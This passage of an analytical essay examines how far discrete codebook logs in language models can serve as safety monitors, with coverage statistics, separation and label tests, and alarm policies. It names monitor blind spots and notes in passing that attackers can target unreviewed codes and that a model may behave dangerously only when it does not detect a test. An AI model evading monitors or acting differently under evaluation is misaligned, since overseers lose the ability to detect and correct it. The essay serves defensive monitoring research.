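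Adding up the limits for separate codes gives absurd results. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three estimates makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. The TokFSM model had 186,145 dead codes. If each fired at its limit of 2.3 times per million tokens, together they would fire 426,000 times per million, yet none fired in 1.3 million tokens.

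### The total for all unseen codes

The Good–Turing estimate gives the combined rate of all unseen codes. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, trace it to Alan Turing's work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely the current one was to have come up before. His estimate for the chance of something new is

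(number of items seen exactly once) / (size of the sample).

An item seen only once was new when it arrived. If a sample still contains many such items, further sampling will probably find more new ones.

McAllester and Schapire prove that, for a sample of m independent draws, the true chance of something new exceeds this estimate by at most

(2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / m)

with probability 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and 1,310,720 tokens, that is about 0.8 percentage points.

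Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many codes appeared exactly once, but that number can't exceed their count of live codes. The attention head with the most live codes had 3,071. Even if each had appeared only once, the estimated share of future assignments falling on unseen codes would be 0.23%, with an upper limit of about 1.04%. So if tokens were independent and future text were of the same kind, reviewers who labelled all 3,071 codes could say that about 99% of this head's future assignments would fall on codes they had reviewed.

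That is a strong claim for a modest amount of work, but it covers only the total probability of unseen codes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that such results do not give a separate limit for each unseen event, so one unseen code might account for most of the remaining 1%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) compares the bias and error of later estimators with those of Good–Turing. Bias matters little here because McAllester and Schapire show that it is at most 1/m, which is less than one in a million for this sample. The assumption that tokens are independent matters far more.

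### When codes fire in runs

Neighbouring tokens usually share a topic, so a topic code can fire on most of the tokens in a passage. Suppose a test has ten passages of 100 tokens, and each passage has its own topic code, which fires on all 100 tokens. No code has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next token brings a new code is zero. Yet the next passage will probably have a new topic and a new code.

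Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, show that a longer sample may not fix this. In their example, a sequence has a huge number of equally common states. At each step it either stays in its current state or jumps to a random one. If it jumps at no more than a quarter of the steps, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability in unseen states averages at most 25%, while the true value is at least 75%.

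The Good–Turing estimate amounts to removing each item in turn and checking whether the same item appears elsewhere in the sample. Pananjady and colleagues' remedy is to remove the item's neighbours as well, so that near-copies can't make a new item look familiar. For a codebook, the natural version is to remove the whole passage. In the example with ten topics, no token's code appears in any other passage, so the estimate rises from zero to 100%, which is about right.

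The rule of three needs a similar correction. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017), in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, found no treatment-related problems after 10,249 treatments of 2,424 children. If treatments were independent, the upper limit was 0.035%. But a child who reacts badly once may do so every time, and if a child's treatments all had the same outcome, the limit was 0.148%, about four times as high, because each child had had about four treatments. Their figures match the formula

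limit = (3/n) × (1 + (g − 1)ρ),

where g is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. For a code unseen in the TokFSM test, where a group is a sequence of 128 tokens, the formula gives:

| Correlation within a sequence | Limit per million tokens | Limit per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 31,000 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 148,000 |
| 1 | 293 | 293,000 |

Garcia and colleagues could not estimate the correlation because they had no events to estimate it from, and a dead code presents the same problem. A developer could use the correlation estimated from live codes, or count sequences instead of individual firings. With 95% confidence, the unseen code appears in fewer than 3 out of every 10,240 sequences, however its firings cluster within them. This bound assumes only that the sequences are independent.

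### How gaps compound across codebooks

A 99% figure for one codebook looks much worse across the 384 in the 24-layer model. Suppose that in each codebook, all the selected codes are reviewed on 99% of tokens, and that the gaps fall independently. The share of tokens with no gap anywhere is then

0.99³⁸⁴ ≈ 0.021,

or about 2%. To get 95% of tokens reviewed throughout, each codebook would have to reach 99.987%.

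The gaps are probably not independent, since an unusual word may trigger rare codes in many codebooks at once. The share of tokens reviewed in every codebook could be anywhere from zero, if the gaps were spread as widely as possible, to 99%, if they all fell on the same tokens. A developer should therefore count fully reviewed tokens directly. The average number of codebooks with a gap is 3.84 per token, however the gaps are distributed.

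Documentation can also make coverage look better by reporting it in a favourable unit. Reviewing 99% of individual log entries still leaves, on average, about 31 of each token's 3,072 entries unreviewed.

The number of codes reviewers would need to label rises steeply with coverage. Code frequencies in a TinyStories model resembled word frequencies, where the second most common item is roughly half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. If the 10,000 codes in a codebook followed that pattern exactly, reviewers could cover half of all assignments by labelling 75 codes, but they would need about 3,760 for 90% and about 9,070 for 99%. Reaching 99% across 384 such codebooks would take almost 3.5 million labels.

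### Rare dangers inside the missing 5%

Suppose 95% of tokens are reviewed throughout. In a billion tokens, that leaves 50 million unreviewed. If the model does something dangerous on 1,000 tokens, all 1,000 could be among those 50 million, and the coverage figure would be the same as if reviewers had labelled every dangerous state.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a model's accuracy into a part for well-represented states and a part for poorly represented ones. The same split works for a monitor:

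share of dangers caught = q × r + (1 − q) × s.

q is the share of *dangerous* states that fall on reviewed codes, r is the monitor's success rate on those states, and s is its success rate on the rest. If the monitor ignores unreviewed codes, s is zero and its overall success rate cannot exceed q. The 95% figure is the share of *all* tokens, which may be very different from q. It is probably higher, because reviewers will start with common codes and the codes for rare behaviour are likely to be rare.

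Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each state by how much harm an error there would do. That is sensible for medical devices, where engineers can list the serious cases, but a developer can't weight an unreviewed code for danger without knowing what it stands for. A more practical approach is to stage examples of dangerous behaviour and measure q on those. If all of 300 staged cases triggered a reviewed code with the right label, the rule of three would put the missed share at 1% at most, though only for cases like the staged ones.

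Coverage also depends on how finely the tool divides up the states. Pal and colleagues studied data from wearable motion sensors, first defining a state as an activity, such as walking. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised the number of states from 14 to 78 and increased the share of poorly represented ones. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They note that merging states can only make coverage look better. A codebook that has collapsed onto one code reaches 100% coverage with one label. A developer who makes the use claim should therefore also report the number of live codes and test separation.

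### Separation: exchanging states that share a code

With an attached codebook, a tester can replace one hidden state with another that shares its code and let the frozen model continue. If its behaviour changes, the code has merged states that the model treats differently. In the two-number example, exchanging (3, 1) and (3, 2) would expose the neuron that responds to only one of them.

The same exchange shows nothing in a built-in codebook, because later layers receive the same vector before and after. Instead, the tester has to compare what the model writes after different passages that contain the code. If the model behaves differently in ways that matter, other codes must carry the distinction, and an alarm based on this code alone would miss it. The tester can then exchange the other codes to find which ones to watch.

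Random sampling is a weak test for rare exceptions. Suppose one state in a thousand assigned to a code is dangerous. A random pair combines a dangerous state with an ordinary one about 0.2% of the time, so 300 pairs would miss the problem 55% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 1,500 pairs per code. Testing all 13,855 live codes of the small TokFSM model alone would take about 21 million comparisons.

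A tester can find more failures for the same effort by choosing pairs that are likely to differ, such as states that share a code but lie far apart. If this search finds no failures, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the pairs aren't a random sample. Developers should report random and targeted tests separately.

The published evidence would support only a narrow claim about which states the codes separate, because the TokFSM comparison of states that share a code covered only the next digit.

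### Meaning: predicting new text and interventions

An interpretation of a code makes testable predictions. If reviewers label a code "fire", it should appear in new passages about fire and not in others. Switching it on should make the model write about fire, and switching it off should have the opposite effect. The language-model experiments of Tamkin and colleagues support the prediction about switching codes on, but only for a few hand-picked topics, not for every reviewed code.

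Testing many labels creates a selection problem. Suppose reviewers test 1,000 labels on 20 passages each, and every label is right 90% of the time. About 120 labels will get a perfect score by luck (0.9²⁰ is 12%). If the developer publishes only those, the documentation will show 100% accuracy for labels that are wrong one time in ten. A second test on fresh passages would reveal this. Supporting an error limit of 1% for a label would take about 300 fresh passages without a mistake.

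The fresh passages must also cover the different positions in which a code can appear. Tamkin and colleagues observed that one layer can store different information at different positions, such as the first or second digit of a TokFSM state, so they advise caution about blanket statements that a layer or head stores a particular concept. A code's label might likewise be accurate at the start of a sentence but not at the end.

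### Why new inputs and further training void the bounds

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that future text comes from the same source as the test text. Suppose a code never fires on encyclopedia articles but fires on one token in ten when the model writes database queries. If 1% of users ask for queries, the code will fire 1,000 times per million tokens, well above the test's limit of 2.3 per million, which holds only for articles.

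An attacker makes this worse by searching for inputs that trigger unreviewed codes instead of drawing inputs from a fixed source. The model may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. If a dangerous behaviour occurs only when the model does not detect a test, a bigger test set won't help.

A developer can watch for changes by comparing code frequencies in deployment with those in the test. Pal and colleagues recommend this monitoring but explain that it cannot replace the first estimate. Even if the inputs have not changed, the model may enter states that were too rare to appear in the test.

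Further training can make the counts and separation tests out of date, as well as the labels, because all of them describe one version of the model. The developer can repeat the counts with little compute and retest a random sample of labels, but the old limits do not apply to the new version. Of the four claims, only the path claim holds both on new inputs and after further training, because it depends only on the wiring.

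### What to do when an unreviewed code appears

The simplest policy is to raise an alarm whenever any unreviewed code appears. If reviewed codes covered 99% of tokens in each of 384 codebooks, and the gaps were independent, the alarm would go off on 98% of tokens. To limit alarms to 1% of 1,000-token answers, unreviewed codes could appear on only about one token in 100,000. In each codebook, they could appear on only about 26 tokens per billion.

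A monitor could instead raise an alarm only when an unusually large number of codebooks have a gap. With an average of 3.84 gaps per token, twelve or more would occur on roughly one token in 1,700 if the gaps were independent. This would reduce the number of alarms but miss a plan that shows up in only one or two codebooks. Alternatively, the monitor could raise an alarm only for codes that never appeared in testing, which is a good reason to keep these dead codes in the model.

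When an alarm does go off, the monitor has three sensible responses, and their costs differ:

- It can flag the passage for a person. If one token in 100,000 triggers an alarm, a billion tokens produce 10,000 alarms, or about 330 hours of reading at two minutes each.
- It can abstain, which means that it refuses to certify the passage and the system pauses. This makes sense before an irreversible action, such as deleting files or sending money, but would be intolerable in the middle of every conversation.
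- It can fall back on a slower check. Anthropic's method of turning hidden states into text, for example, would be affordable for one token in 100,000.

The third option looks best for routine use because it reserves human attention for cases where two checks give cause for concern. But it depends on the second check working in unfamiliar states, where that check may also be unreliable.

Most alarms will be false if danger is rare enough. If a monitor catches all 1,000 dangerous tokens in a billion but also raises 10,000 false alarms, only 9% of its alarms are real. *The First Positive* (2022) describes a medical test that had produced no false positives in 13,000 cases. By the rule of three, the test could still have a false positive rate as high as 3 in 13,000, so for the rare condition in question, the chance that a positive result was correct could be anywhere from 1.7% to 100%. Similarly,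 a developer who has seen no false alarms in a small trial knows very little about what share of the alarms in deployment will be real.

Statistical methods for deciding when to abstain have the same weakness as the coverage estimates. Conformal prediction, for example, uses examples with known answers to choose a range of answers that will contain the right one at a chosen rate. Pal and colleagues point out that this guarantee depends on the examples being representative of actual use, and that errors can still concentrate in poorly represented states.

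### A tool that marks its own gaps

A defender of codebooks could accept all of these limits and reply that a monitor doesn't need full coverage if it can identify what it doesn't cover. Every code in a codebook layer either has a label or doesn't, so the monitor can tell at once which part of the log nobody has reviewed. A linear probe doesn't provide this information. It gives every hidden state a score, including states unlike anything in its training data, and the score alone doesn't show which states those are.

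This reply is right about unreviewed codes, provided that the codebooks are built in and the path claim holds. With a bypass or an attached codebook, the model may use information that does not appear in the log, even as an unknown code. If both conditions hold, a developer could review a few thousand common codes and treat the rest as unknown, which would provide a useful extra check for moderate effort. Tamkin and colleagues suggest using codes to raise alerts like this. They add that a classifier trained on labelled examples may often detect a particular feature better, so codes seem most useful for behaviour that nobody has collected examples of.

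The reply works less well for codes that have labels. If a reviewed code is overloaded or its label is wrong, the log shows a familiar entry and the monitor has no reason to look further. The codebook can also assign familiar codes to an unfamiliar state, because it has to give every state some code.

A developer could look for such mistakes by running the slower check on a random sample of passages that raised no alarm. If the slower check was reliable and found nothing in 3,000 independently chosen passages, the rule of three would give an approximate 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on the missed share. At that limit, a million passages that raised no alarm would still include about 1,000 misses.
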